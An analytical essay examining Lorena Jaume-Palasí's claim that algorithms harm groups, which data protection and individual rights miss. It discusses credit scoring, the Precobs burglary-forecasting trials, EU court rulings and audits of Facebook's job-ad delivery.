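# Lorena Jaume-Palasí on the collective harms of algorithms

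## Who Lorena Jaume-Palasí is, and her claim that algorithms see groups

Lorena Jaume-Palasí is a Spanish researcher who works on the ethics and legal philosophy of automation. She and the journalist Matthias Spielkamp are among the founders of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that examines automated decisions that affect society. She later founded the Ethical Tech Society, which studies the social effects of automation more broadly. According to NEXT Conference's speaker biography, *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, the Spanish government appointed her to its High-Level Expert Council on Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in 2017. According to Burg Hülshoff's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, it also appointed her to a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Her best-known argument is about algorithmic systems, meaning software that sorts, ranks, predicts or decides by calculation, together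 with the people and rules around it. She argues that these systems treat people as groups, while law and ethics protect them as individuals, so much of the harm goes unnoticed.

She made the case at length in *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* (2017), an AlgorithmWatch working paper she wrote with Spielkamp. She later published *Why we are failing to understand the societal impact of artificial intelligence* (2019) in the journal *Social Research* and a closely related essay in the Catalan journal *Revista IDEES*, both as sole author. The essay dates from January 2019 at the earliest, because it cites a web page she consulted that month.

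Her view had changed by then. McNulty (2014), in *Ethics, Privacy and Discrimination in the Age of Big Data*, printed a talk that Jaume-Palasí gave as a lecturer and doctoral candidate in Munich. In it she denied that big data called for new ethical principles, arguing that justice and freedom from discrimination do not depend on how much data there is. Three years later she and Spielkamp called the existing ethical and legal criteria unsuitable, or at least inadequate, for algorithms. The emphasis on the collective was new, but the two positions are otherwise close. In 2014 she already complained that lawmakers had set out to protect data when they should have named the values at stake, and in 2017 she still wanted an ethics that would not change with each new technology.

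### Personal data and consent

The law she takes issue with is mostly data protection law. In the European Union, the main such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, as well as customer numbers and phone location histories if someone could trace them to a person.

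An organisation that wants to process such data needs a stated purpose and a legal ground. The most familiar ground is consent, which people usually give by ticking a box. They must agree freely to a particular use and know what the agreement covers. Other grounds include carrying out a contract, as a bank does, and meeting a legal obligation, as a tax office does. People can also ask an organisation what data it holds about them and have it correct mistakes. The regulation applies only to data that can be linked to a person, and much of her criticism of it starts from that limit.

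### From records to a group profile

Her first premise is about method, and it is easiest to follow in the order in which people build a system.

In her Revista IDEES essay, Jaume-Palasí lists the choices people make before software that predicts burglaries can calculate anything: which categories of data to use, how old the data may be, and which kinds of crime to include and relate to one another. She adds that data do not capture some social circumstances at all. The software then searches the records for regularities. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp describe the results as patterns found by induction, "nothing more than statements of probability". On their account, any verdict on a person comes from the people who interpret the pattern or set up the system to act on it, not from the pattern itself.

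A pattern also defines a group of people, made up of everyone who shares the traits in it. A group profile is a statistical description of such a group that an organisation then applies to anyone with those traits. These groups don't have to match the ones people recognise in ordinary life. *Algorithmen und Diskriminierung* (2021), an interview with her for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's podcast, includes the example of the single suburban mother with a migrant background who always borrows certain cars. Nobody campaigns for that group, and its members don't know they belong to it.

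Last, the system matches a new person to a profile. In *Conversación con Lorena Jaume Palasí* (2021), an interview in the yearbook of the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, she explains that statistical profiles leave out a person's individual traits so that the person fits into a collective as a generic member.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans on file, and 4% of the borrowers defaulted. Someone at the lender decided to record age, housing and district, and the software finds that 12% of the 400 borrowers who were under 30 and rented in one particular district defaulted. A 27-year-old who rents in that district then applies for a loan. The lender has never dealt with her before, and the system prices her loan based on a 12% risk of default.

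That costs her about €95 on a one-year loan of €1,000, if defaulters repay nothing and the lender only wants to break even. If *p* is the risk of default, the interest has to be 1,000 × *p*/(1 − *p*) euros, which is about €42 at 4% and €136 at 12%. Of the 400 earlier borrowers in her group, 352, or 88%, repaid in full. If she is like them, the extra €95 she pays covers other people's defaults.

The lender correctly calculated a frequency of 12 per cent for the 400, but that figure doesn't show whether she belongs with the 352 or the 48.

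Much also depends on which grouping the designers pick. In her slides for *Technikneutrale Ethik* (2017), a talk at a data protection conference in Kiel, Jaume-Palasí used a small table of offenders among German and foreign residents of four districts.

| District | Germans | Offenders | Rate | Foreigners | Offenders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 15 | 3.00% | 700 | 10 | 1.43% |
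| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | 150 | 1 | 0.67% |
| C | 1,500 | 4 | 0.27% | 100 | 0 | 0.00% |
| D | 7,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 50 | 0 | 0.00% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 1,000 | 11 | 1.10% |

Overall, the foreign residents offend at more than three times the German rate, but in every district they offend at a lower rate than the Germans. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 70% of the foreigners live in district A, where rates are high for everybody, compared with 5% of the Germans. A system that grouped people by nationality alone would rate a foreigner from district A as a higher risk than a German neighbour. If it grouped them by nationality and district, it would use the same records to rate the foreigner as the lower risk. A person's profile therefore reflects a choice about whom to group them with, and that choice comes before any fact about them.

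### Personalisation as a finer sieve

An obvious objection is that modern systems no longer use such crude groups. Two people who open the same shopping site or video service see different things, and the selection can suit each of them surprisingly well.

Jaume-Palasí answers in Revista IDEES that personalisation feels like individual treatment but is technically "relational", because it places a person in a very specific collective of similar people. An advertiser's system assigns someone to many categories, well beyond age, gender and social status. Together, these categories form a detailed profile that many other people share. She thinks people mistake this detail for individuality.

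Other writers have independently made much the same point. Phan and Wark studied Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories, which let advertisers reach users whose behaviour suggested an affinity with a demographic group. They argue that a platform can address users as individuals only after grouping them by their likeness to others. The research project People Like You argues in *Personalisation in the expanded field* that these techniques are new in how well they can categorise people, an ability that keeps growing more sophisticated, and that they target the category they have assigned a person to, whether or not the person fits it.

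Adding detail does not change the kind of knowledge the lender has. Suppose the lender adds a third trait, a permanent job. Of the 400 young renters, 250 had one and defaulted at 6%; the other 150 defaulted at 22%. The applicant has a permanent job, so her estimated risk halves to 6%, although nothing about her or her finances has changed. The lender has only moved her to a different group. It can keep splitting the groups by profession, phone model, or the hour at which applicants filled in the form, but each split makes them smaller. In a group of ten, one more or one fewer default moves the rate by ten percentage points. A group of one has no default rate until the loan has ended, when the prediction is no longer needed. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem: one person belongs to indefinitely many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone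 do not settle which group should determine that person's estimated risk.

Many systems now in use don't sort people into explicit groups. They fit a formula to past cases and use it to score any combination of traits, including combinations that no earlier customer had. Her claim still holds in a looser sense, because the weights in the formula come from what happened to other people. But the "collective" is then everyone in the training data, with each person counting for more or less depending on how similar they are to the person being scored, and it has no definite list of members.

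### How far the premise reaches

Kohl points out in *The Pixelated Person* that attempts to predict loan defaults, fraudulent insurance claims or reoffending are nothing new. An insurer who charges young drivers more is doing what the invented lender does. Jaume-Palasí's premise is about statistics and holds for the insurer's tables too, so it cannot show on its own that algorithms have created a new moral problem. To show that, she also needs something else, such as the number of decisions now made this way or the fact that people cannot recognise the groups they are in.

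There are also systems that work largely from one person's data. A heart monitor can raise an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves that person's usual range. A chatbot can use what someone told it last week, even if the underlying model was trained on text from millions of other people. Jaume-Palasí's statement that AI systems "do not understand individuals" may still be true of these systems, depending on what counts as understanding. If it means that they only handle people as members of a group, it is too broad. It fits best when an organisation wants to predict something about a person's future, which covers most of the cases she cares about, including credit and policing.

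Jaume-Palasí acknowledges that face recognition is a harder case for her claim about groups, because its purpose is often to identify one person. In *Inequality + Discrimination with Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, an Oxfam podcast interview by Steglich (2023), she described a methodological conflict, because people want certainty about an individual from a technique that builds standard categories and returns probabilities. The system might report a 96% likelihood that a face belongs to a certain person, and a human then has to judge from the context whether the match is good.

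This is right about the method, but it doesn't distinguish between describing a person and singling one out. A profile describes someone only in the way it describes everyone else with the same traits. Group statistics can still lead to a decision about a particular person. A border guard who acts on the 96% stops one traveller. The lender, likewise, sends its offer to one applicant by name, and she pays the €95.

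So the premise alone does not establish that the harm is collective. The applicant has a loss she could state in euros and a contract with her name on it, and individual rights were made for cases like this. But she would struggle to show that anyone wronged her in particular, since the lender treated her exactly as it treats everyone with her traits.

### We-rationality and I-rationality

In the 2017 working paper, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp have one category for processes that concern the public as a whole and another for "individual goods", or algorithmic services directed at individuals. The second category includes services that people choose for themselves, such as fitness trackers and music apps, and services that concern a person but that somebody else uses, such as credit scoring or software that helps an embassy decide on a visa.

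They acknowledge a problem with the two categories. Most algorithms that individuals use are personalisation algorithms, which use patterns to sort people into profiles rather than treating them as specific individuals. If every such service works on collectives, it would be reasonable to move them all into the public category, and the distinction would then serve no purpose.

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp answer that two different "logics of action" are involved, an idea they take from the theory of "we-rationality" in a 2008 work by Smerilli. In that theory, people using I-rationality ask what serves their own interests, and people using we-rationality ask what serves the common good. Either mode can exclude the other. Someone who votes for a tax that will leave them poorer is therefore not being irrational, because they are asking what serves the common good. The two conclude that an ethics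 for collectives must follow a different logic from an ethics of individual interests.

This reply does not answer the objection, which was about how the software computes, because it describes how people deliberate. They also cannot attribute either mode of reasoning to the software, since they insist a few pages earlier that "programmes do not act". The modes must then belong to the people who build, use or judge a system, and these people can look at the same system in both ways. The loan applicant asks whether €136 is a fair price for her, and a city council might ask what happens to a district whose young tenants all pay more to borrow. The two modes of reasoning raise different questions about the lender's software, but they provide no basis for classifying the software under either mode.

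The paper gives a better basis for the distinction a couple of pages later, when it discusses control. People can usually stop using a music app or switch to another, but they can rarely withdraw from a credit score, and some do not know they have one. This basis depends on a person's relationship to the service, not on its mathematics, so the objection about profiles does not apply. But it does not make credit scoring a purely individual matter. If the lender made the same €1,000 offer to 400 new borrowers like the applicant, and the default rate was again 12%, the 352 who repaid would each pay €95 more than at the general rate. The district would lose about €33,000 in total, which none of their contracts would show.

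## Why she thinks data protection and consent miss the harm

Nobody could complain to a data protection authority about the district's €33,000 loss. A borrower can complain about how the lender handled their own data, but not about the combined effect of all the offers on the area. Jaume-Palasí gives four arguments for why the law doesn't cover losses like this, and some are much stronger than others.

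### Trees and the forest

In *A society is more than the sum of its individuals*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut, Jaume-Palasí compares individuals to trees and society to a forest. She argues that German lawmakers try to control the forest by regulating single trees, because fundamental rights and data protection rights belong to individuals.

She calls the underlying habit methodological individualism. Social scientists usually use the term for the view that social events should be explained by what individuals do, but she uses it to mean that law and ethics take the individual as the unit to assess and protect. In Revista IDEES she traces the habit to constitutional theory, which put rights before duties and held that political power is legitimate if it protects individuals' fundamental rights. In her reading of Hobbes, the state granted people limited rights to end civil war and make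 cooperation possible, so rights were a means to having a society at all. She thinks later theorists forgot this.

She also argues that this individualism fails individuals. A pet dog eats alone, while vervet monkeys feed in order of rank, but the dog is no freer, since it depends on its owner. Human autonomy, she says, likewise depends on the social framework in which people use their rights.

It is less clear what a harm to the forest would be. Her wording supports the reading that people can be harmed even where nobody has violated their human or fundamental rights. If better-off residents leave a district, for example, those who stay lose neighbours and customers, and perhaps a school, but none of them could show that anyone had violated their rights. This claim is plausible, and her argument doesn't need the stronger one that a society can be worse off even though none of its members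 is, which is hard to believe. She accepts that some fields of law, including labour law and spatial planning, already have collective criteria, but she objects that data protection, where officials turn first when software is involved, has none.

### Data about nobody in particular

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp observe that regulators first sort automated processes by whether they use personal data. They argue that processes that use no personal data, including those that use anonymous data, can still steer whole populations, and that data protection law does not cover them.

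One of her examples is the fitness app Strava, which published a world map of its users' running and cycling routes. Strava had anonymised the data, but in places such as Helmand province in Afghanistan almost all its users were foreign soldiers, so their routes revealed the outlines of military bases. The case shows that anonymous data can endanger people. But an attack on a base would injure particular soldiers, so the example doesn't show that the harm is collective in her sense.

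She relies more on Precobs, a commercial program that German police forces used to forecast burglaries. Its forecasts use a pattern that criminologists call the near repeat. After one burglary, the risk of another rises nearby for a few days, probably because professional burglars return to places they know. Baden-Württemberg tested a version of the program in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe.

1. The developers analysed about five years of burglary records to find areas where follow-up burglaries had been common, and features of a crime that tended to precede them, such as the method of entry or the type of goods stolen.
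2. The police imported new burglary reports three times a day.
3. If a new burglary lay in one of those areas and had the right features, the program proposed an alert, which a trained officer accepted or rejected. Officers could also create alerts themselves for burglaries just outside the areas.
4. The local station received a map with a circle of 500 metres around the burglary, and sent more patrols there for seven days.

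To satisfy data protection requirements, the program assigned each burglary to a unit of at least five households rather than working with addresses. It also did not name suspects.

Jaume-Palasí writes that the data protection authorities authorised the software because it processed no personal data and so fell outside their remit. In Baden-Württemberg the regulator was more active than this suggests. According to *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), a press release from the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg), the office had followed Precobs from the start and judged it lawful. The commissioner, Stefan Brink, then criticised it publicly, saying that not everything lawful is sensible and that security tools must prove their worth. Her argument still holds on this point, because he had no legal means of acting on that opinion. The household rule had made the data anonymous,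 which put the software outside data protection law.

She also describes the data a little too favourably, listing only the type of crime, the time and the place. Egbert and Krasmann (2019), who studied police forecasting in German-speaking countries, found that Baden-Württemberg also fed in purchased data on neighbourhoods, including the share of migrants and the unemployment rate. The automatic forecasts drew on police records, while the purchased data gave background to the officers running the program. Since these officers created many of the alerts by hand, a district's ethnic make-up could have influenced where patrols went without anyone processing any individual's data.

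### What the evaluations measured

The state police commissioned a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg to evaluate the software twice. The first evaluation ran from late October 2015 to April 2016 and had no randomised control group. Brink's office said it showed hardly any positive effect, because burglaries had also fallen slightly in places without the software. The institute itself saw some encouraging signs but could not tell whether the software had caused them. The police let the licence lapse at the end of 2016, partly because of this result, and began a second trial in August 2017.

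That trial included what Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, call the first true experimental design in an evaluation of German policing. During the winter months, accepted alerts were randomly either sent to the local station or kept in a control group, where officers responded to the burglary as they normally would. There were 273 relayed alerts over the eleven months of the evaluation. GPS data from patrol cars showed that police spent about 100% to 125% more time than usual in the alert areas, compared with about 30% to 75% more after burglaries without a relayed alert.

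The effect on crime was small. Gerstner and Dohse estimate that each relayed alert prevented 0.29 follow-up burglaries on average, or about one for every three or four alerts. Stuttgart's police spent about 79 hours on each alert, so at that rate preventing one burglary took about 270 hours of police time.

Even this estimate deserves some doubt. Before adjustment, 82% of the relayed automatic alerts had no follow-up burglary, against 67% in the control group. For alerts that officers had created by hand, the figures were 73% and 84%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 0.29 appears only after adjustment for other factors, including police presence, which the alerts themselves increase. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can undo the benefit of randomising. The evaluators also could not tell whether burglars had moved to the next town.

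Jaume-Palasí asked instead whether residents would feel safer with more police around, or whether those who could afford it would move away. She also asked whether the forecasts would reinforce an ethnic bias already present in the records, and so damage a city's social cohesion. She and Spielkamp had warned that heavy policing could help create no-go areas, because it suggests "a massive security problem rather than more security".

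The evaluators confirmed the first step in this chain, the extra police presence. They also found that in the first pilot, 64% of the burglaries in the city of Karlsruhe fell in areas where an alert was possible, compared with 4% in the rural district of Calw. They surveyed police officers about the software, but not residents. It remains unknown whether anyone felt less safe or moved away, or whether alerts fell more heavily on migrant neighbourhoods than burglaries did.

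Some of these fears are more likely than others to come true. A week of extra patrol cars within 500 metres of a burglary is unlikely to create a no-go area, and only repeated alerts in the same streets could plausibly drive people out. Her comparison with football matches, where she says research shows that visible police make hooligans more violent, is weak evidence of how residents react to a passing patrol car. Bias in the records is also less of a danger with burglary than with drug offences, because victims usually report a break-in whether or not police are nearby. The question of whether residents feel safe is harder to dismiss. Egbert and Krasmann report that police in the Swiss canton of Aargau, who publish some of their alerts, take care to name different areas each time, partly to avoid making residents feel unsafe.

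Another weakness of the example is Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp's claim that such policing does not discriminate against individuals because they can move to another part of the city. Poorer residents often can't, as Jaume-Palasí herself assumes when she asks about an exodus. The alerts also led to checks on individuals. In the first pilot, officers recorded an average of 16.5 identity checks and 9.4 vehicle checks per alert. Anyone they stopped had individual rights under police law, even if they could not have challenged the forecast that brought the officers to the street.

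interface, a Berlin think tank on technology policy, reads the same facts in the opposite way. Its policy brief concludes that German predictive policing does not interfere with civil rights, since the systems process only information about places. It also concedes that their effect on crime is hardly demonstrable, but sees enough other potential to continue with care. Jaume-Palasí could accept nearly all of this. What she denies is that the absence of an interference with rights settles whether the software is harmless.

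Bavaria adopted the Precobs software permanently in 2015, and Baden-Württemberg planned to continue its second trial until April 2019. The Bavarian state government pointed to a fall in burglaries of 42% in the monitored parts of Munich and 17.5% in those of Middle Franconia, but these figures have no comparison group, and burglary was falling across Germany and Europe from about 2015. According to AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss arm of the organisation Jaume-Palasí co-founded, the canton of Basel-Landschaft stopped using Precobs in 2020 because it no longer met the demands of crime analysis.

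### Consent

Nobody asked, or needed to ask, the residents of Stuttgart for consent. Jaume-Palasí's argument about consent concerns apps and websites that do ask for it. In her CIDOB interview she called any process that shifts the responsibility for judgement onto the user "poco ético" (not very ethical), and gave privacy consents as the example. She said users cannot be expected to understand and properly judge the terms, especially when the conditions are confusing. Making the process transparent does not solve this. She compared the situation to the arrival of cars in streets full of horses and pedestrians, before there were traffic rules, because societies have not yet worked out what each person needs to know and decide.

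Her argument is hard to dispute as a description of cookie banners, but it only partly succeeds as a criticism of the GDPR. An organisation that has someone's consent must still limit the data it collects, keep it secure and answer for what it does with it. Her argument is a good reason to rely more on these duties and less on consent, but it doesn't show that people should lose the power to refuse. Patients can't fully judge an operation either, and the usual answer is to hold surgeons to professional standards as well as ask for the patient's consent.

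### Data as a shared language

German lawyers base data protection on informational self-determination, the idea that people should decide for themselves how others disclose and use data about them. In *Self-Determination in a Networked Society*, Jaume-Palasí (2018) calls this a confusion of categories. She argues that autonomy is about the will and only has meaning among other people, whose wills and rules a person has to reckon with, so a trapper living alone in Alaska has no use for it. Data, by contrast, are the technical side of communication, the medium in which people express their wills to one another, so claiming self-determination over data is like claiming sole control over English because one speaks it.

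The comparison works better against the slogan "my data belong to me" than against the law. In its 1983 census judgment, which established informational self-determination, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court denied that people have absolute control over "their" data. The judges described the individual as a person who develops within a community and depends on communication. They described personal information as a picture of social reality that does not belong to the person concerned alone. They also held that a free democracy needs citizens who can decide for themselves, which is close to her own view of autonomy.

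The analogy also leaves out who holds the data. Every speaker can use English, but few people can see a phone company's location records. Someone who objects to the sale of those records wants some say over who sees where they have been, not ownership of a shared resource.

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp put the point better when they write that control over personal data is one of many ways to achieve autonomy, not an end in itself. A loan applicant could control every record about herself and still pay a price the lender calculated from other people's defaults.

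### What the GDPR can do

A defender of the GDPR can reply that the regulation relies much less on the vigilant individual than she suggests. An organisation must assess the impact of processing before it starts if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions always requires an assessment. If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, order changes, ban the processing and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ban protects everyone whose data the system would have used, including people who never knew about it.

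The EU Court of Justice has also applied the GDPR to group profiles, in two cases on credit scoring. In the first, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If so, the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court closed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

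The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025, in case C-203/22, the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

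These judgments weaken her claim that individual rights cannot deal with classification by group. The loan applicant could learn that she was charged more because of her district, and if enough of her neighbours asked, they might find a pattern. But each of them would have to ask, and no one would have to tell them how the scores had affected the district as a whole.

The defence fails altogether for Precobs. The GDPR does not cover police work against crime. A separate EU directive does, and it has its own impact assessments, but it too applies only to personal data.

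In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. Information would count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation itself had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person, regardless of whether others could. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 to reject this change. As the Commission drafted it, the change would widen the gap she describes, because the GDPR would apply less often to companies that work with data stripped of names. A broader definition would help only partly, since a burglary forecast affects a street whether or not anyone knows who lives there.

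### Other people's data

Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. In *The Data Delusion*, which he wrote as managing director of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Martin Tisné argues that other people's data now affect a person more than data about that person do. He compares the threat to climate change, which is both societal and personal. His examples include job and housing advertisements that discriminate by race or gender. Most of these harms have individual victims, even if the victims don't know it, so they are closer to the lender's case than to the harms to a whole city that worry Jaume-Palasí.

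The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen explains the mechanism in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2021). She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations among people who share relevant traits. Data law deals mostly with the vertical relation, but companies collect data largely because they can use what they learn about one person to infer things about others.

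This gives a stronger argument against relying on consent than Jaume-Palasí's, which depends on users being unable to judge what they agree to. For Viljoen, consent would be inadequate even if every user understood the terms perfectly, because the person who agrees is often not the one who bears the consequences. The 400 earlier borrowers could all have consented with full knowledge, and the applicant would still pay the higher rate. Viljoen concludes that neither owning one's data nor having more individual control over it is enough, and proposes, as Jaume-Palasí does not, that people decide through democratic institutions which uses of data are legitimate.

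Another option is to give groups a right to privacy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that groups can hold such a right as groups, and that it does not reduce to the rights of their members. In their 2017 paper, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp list group privacy among the approaches they criticise. They cite Bart Schermer, who argued, in almost the same words as Jaume-Palasí, that profiling makes the identity of individuals irrelevant. He therefore rejected individual data privacy and called for a right of collectives instead.

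They object to the family of approaches in which they place him. They say these approaches restrict technical processes when ethics should address human action, and declare information private when society ought to argue about it openly. If everyone treated pregnancy as purely private to prevent discrimination, pregnant women would have to disappear from public life. This is a fair warning about secrecy, but it doesn't refute group privacy, because a group's right could be a right to know about a profile and contest it, without hiding anything.

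A more serious difficulty is who would exercise the right. For seven days, a Precobs alert covers everyone within 500 metres of a burglary. These people have no spokesperson, most of them don't know about the alert, and it would expire before they could organise.

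## Why she treats discrimination as structural

Jaume-Palasí thinks discrimination law also falls short in protecting collectives, though it seems better suited to the task because it starts from groups that people already recognise, such as women or ethnic minorities.

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp make the case with the example of a man they call Mr. M. Neo-Nazis harass him because they see his darker skin and assign him to the collective of "refugees". They have nothing against him in particular, and they don't care whether he really is a refugee.

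Modern states respond to discrimination by giving every citizen individual rights, which Mr. M. can use to take these men to court. Even if he wins, other men with dark skin are still targets for anyone who shares the defendants' views. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp conclude that individual rights are not enough to give certain collectives structural protection.

The example shows that discrimination is about groups, but it is an odd choice for showing that discrimination is structural. Structural discrimination is disadvantage that social arrangements and standards produce for a group, whether or not anyone intends it, but neo-Nazis discriminate intentionally. A conviction might also deter others, so Mr. M.'s individual right could give the group a little protection.

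Equality law is also less individualistic than she suggests. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A court has to compare groups to find indirect discrimination, and it doesn't need proof that anyone intended harm.

The law has more trouble with the groups that software creates. Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, describes three mismatches. Equality law mostly deals with one ground at a time, such as sex or age, while profiles combine many traits. It focuses on a causal link between the ground and the treatment, while software relies on correlations. Its list of grounds is fixed, but software can sort people by anything, including the cars they borrow. Xenidis thinks judges could close much of this gap by reading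 the protected grounds as ways of capturing how society produces disadvantage. This account of discrimination is also structural, but it still works through existing rights.

### Standards that leave people out

Jaume-Palasí gives examples of discrimination without hostility. In Revista IDEES she describes an automatic soap dispenser that fails to detect darker hands because it relies on near-infrared light, which works poorly on darker skin. Its developers and testers had lighter skin, so they didn't notice the problem for a long time. She compares it to an underpass that is too low for buses, which lets private cars through but shuts out people who can only afford public transport. In both cases, she says, the designers built assumptions about people into a standard that does "not reflect otherness".

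Engineers could fix the dispenser with a different sensor and a wider range of testers, but Jaume-Palasí thinks categories of skin colour have a deeper problem. In her interview with Steglich, she said that Google might use ten skin colours to identify people, but skin colour is a continuum, and even 200 categories would not cover it. Technicians would answer that so many categories make a system unmanageable. She concludes that simplifying skin colour in this way inherently creates discrimination.

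I would need to know what the categories are for before accepting that, and so would anyone building the dispenser.

Suppose skin tone runs from 0 to 100 and a designer divides it into ten equal bands, each labelled by its midpoint. Nobody is more than 5 points from their label. With 200 bands, the largest gap is a quarter of a point. Adding bands never removes the gap completely, but with enough of them it stops affecting whether the soap comes out.

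Crude categories can also expose a failure. Xenidis cites tests by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers sorted the faces only into lighter and darker, female and male, and found that the programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

### What "discriminate" means

A database summary of the 2021 interview *Algorithmen und Diskriminierung* reports the broader claim that algorithms inevitably discriminate, because there will always be people who fit no classification. Whether this is true depends on which of three meanings "discriminate" has.

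- Distinguishing: the lender's software gives renters and homeowners different risks of default.
- Misclassifying: a system for taking biometric photographs tells people of Asian descent that their eyes are closed when they are open, an example Jaume-Palasí gave Steglich.
- Wrongfully disadvantaging: an employer rejects applicants because they are women, or uses a test that burdens women for no good reason.

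Any system that sorts people distinguishes between them, so her claim is true in that sense, but this doesn't establish harm. Her reason, that some people fit no category, supports the claim that these systems misclassify people, but doesn't show that they wrongfully disadvantage them. For example, if a music app misjudges a listener with unusual tastes, the listener can skip the song.

People can also suffer wrongful disadvantage when they are classified correctly. Mr. M.'s harassers may have misclassified him as a refugee, but they would wrong a real refugee just as much.

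Misclassification becomes a harm to a group when the errors and their consequences keep falling on the same people. Jaume-Palasí came closer to saying this in 2023, when she told Steglich that such standards serve people who happen to match them or who already have the better position in society. This claim is more useful than the one from 2021 because researchers can test it.

### Job ads on Facebook

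In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook steered job ads towards particular groups when the advertiser had not asked it to. They wrote ads for eleven kinds of job and ran each with five images: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a picture without people. All the ads had the same target audience and bidding strategy, and they ran during the same 24 hours, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers.

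In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black.

In a separate experiment, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among US users, men still made up about 60% of the audience for ads with hidden male images, compared with about 45% for ads with hidden female images. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images automatically.

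This is closer to what Jaume-Palasí means by a collective harm than Mr. M.'s case is. If 1,000 people see the lumber ad and 900 are men, an even split would have included 400 more women. Nobody can say which 400, and a woman who never saw the ad doesn't know she missed it. This can happen without the software making a mistake about any individual woman.

The experiments measured who saw the ads, not who applied or got a job. Ali and colleagues did not claim that all lumber ads behave like theirs, or treat every skew as wrong. Facebook might have been predicting, correctly, that fewer women would click. To limit how far differences in qualifications could explain a skew, a follow-up study compared ads for jobs with the same qualifications at companies with mostly male or mostly female staff. The Intercept (2021) reported that Facebook still showed the ads for the mostly male companies to more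 men and the ads for the mostly female companies to more women.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since changed its system. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it agreed to even out the delivery of housing ads, and it voluntarily extended the change to job and credit ads. The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with the group's share of the views that the eligible audience normally receives. It then raises or lowers bids to bring the two shares closer. Skew is half the sum of the differences, so an ad that goes 90% to men when the expected share is 50% has a skew of ½ × (40 + 40), or 40 percentage points. For most housing ads, the settlement requires a skew below 10 percentage points.

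In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the new system by running the same ads with and without it. One ad was for a hair product that they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women. Without the correction, 60% to 65% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a housing ad, the share fell to about 43%, close to the expected 42%. When they labelled it as a job ad, the share was 55% to 60%. The results suggest that the voluntary correction for job ads is much weaker than the compulsory one for housing. However, they ran each version only three times and did not use real job ads, so the test does not replicate the 2019 experiments.

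Measuring a system's effects on groups can also mislead. In their audit, Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's measure counts views rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that a US state agency's Google ads for a small-business website went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male, although the agency wanted an even split. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, submitted profiles that were identical except for gender to China's four largest job boards. The jobs recommended to the female profiles paid only 0.2% less. But the male and female profiles they compared sought the same kind of work, so the test would not detect a system that shows lumber jobs to men and cashier jobs to women.

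### Hiding data and collecting more

The Facebook researchers used voter records to study race because the company does not report the race of an ad's viewers. Auditors can try to infer race or gender instead, but Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, found that errors in these inferences can make them miss a real skew.

This supports Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp's 2017 argument against keeping certain data, such as ethnic origin in hiring, out of automated decisions. They admit that their example of pregnant women disappearing from public life is somewhat exaggerated, but say that secrecy would not resolve the conflict and would make discrimination impossible to monitor. They say the same about hiding homosexuality, skin colour or a visible illness.

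The example is overstated, because a rule that stops employers asking about pregnancy doesn't require anyone to hide at home. The technical argument is stronger. Angela Müller, who runs AlgorithmWatch CH, told Knobel (2024), in *Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln*, that hiring software can infer gender from hobbies even when a CV leaves it out. Alan Mislove, one of the 2019 researchers, said in ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers* that removing a few protected features was unlikely to give meaningful protection.

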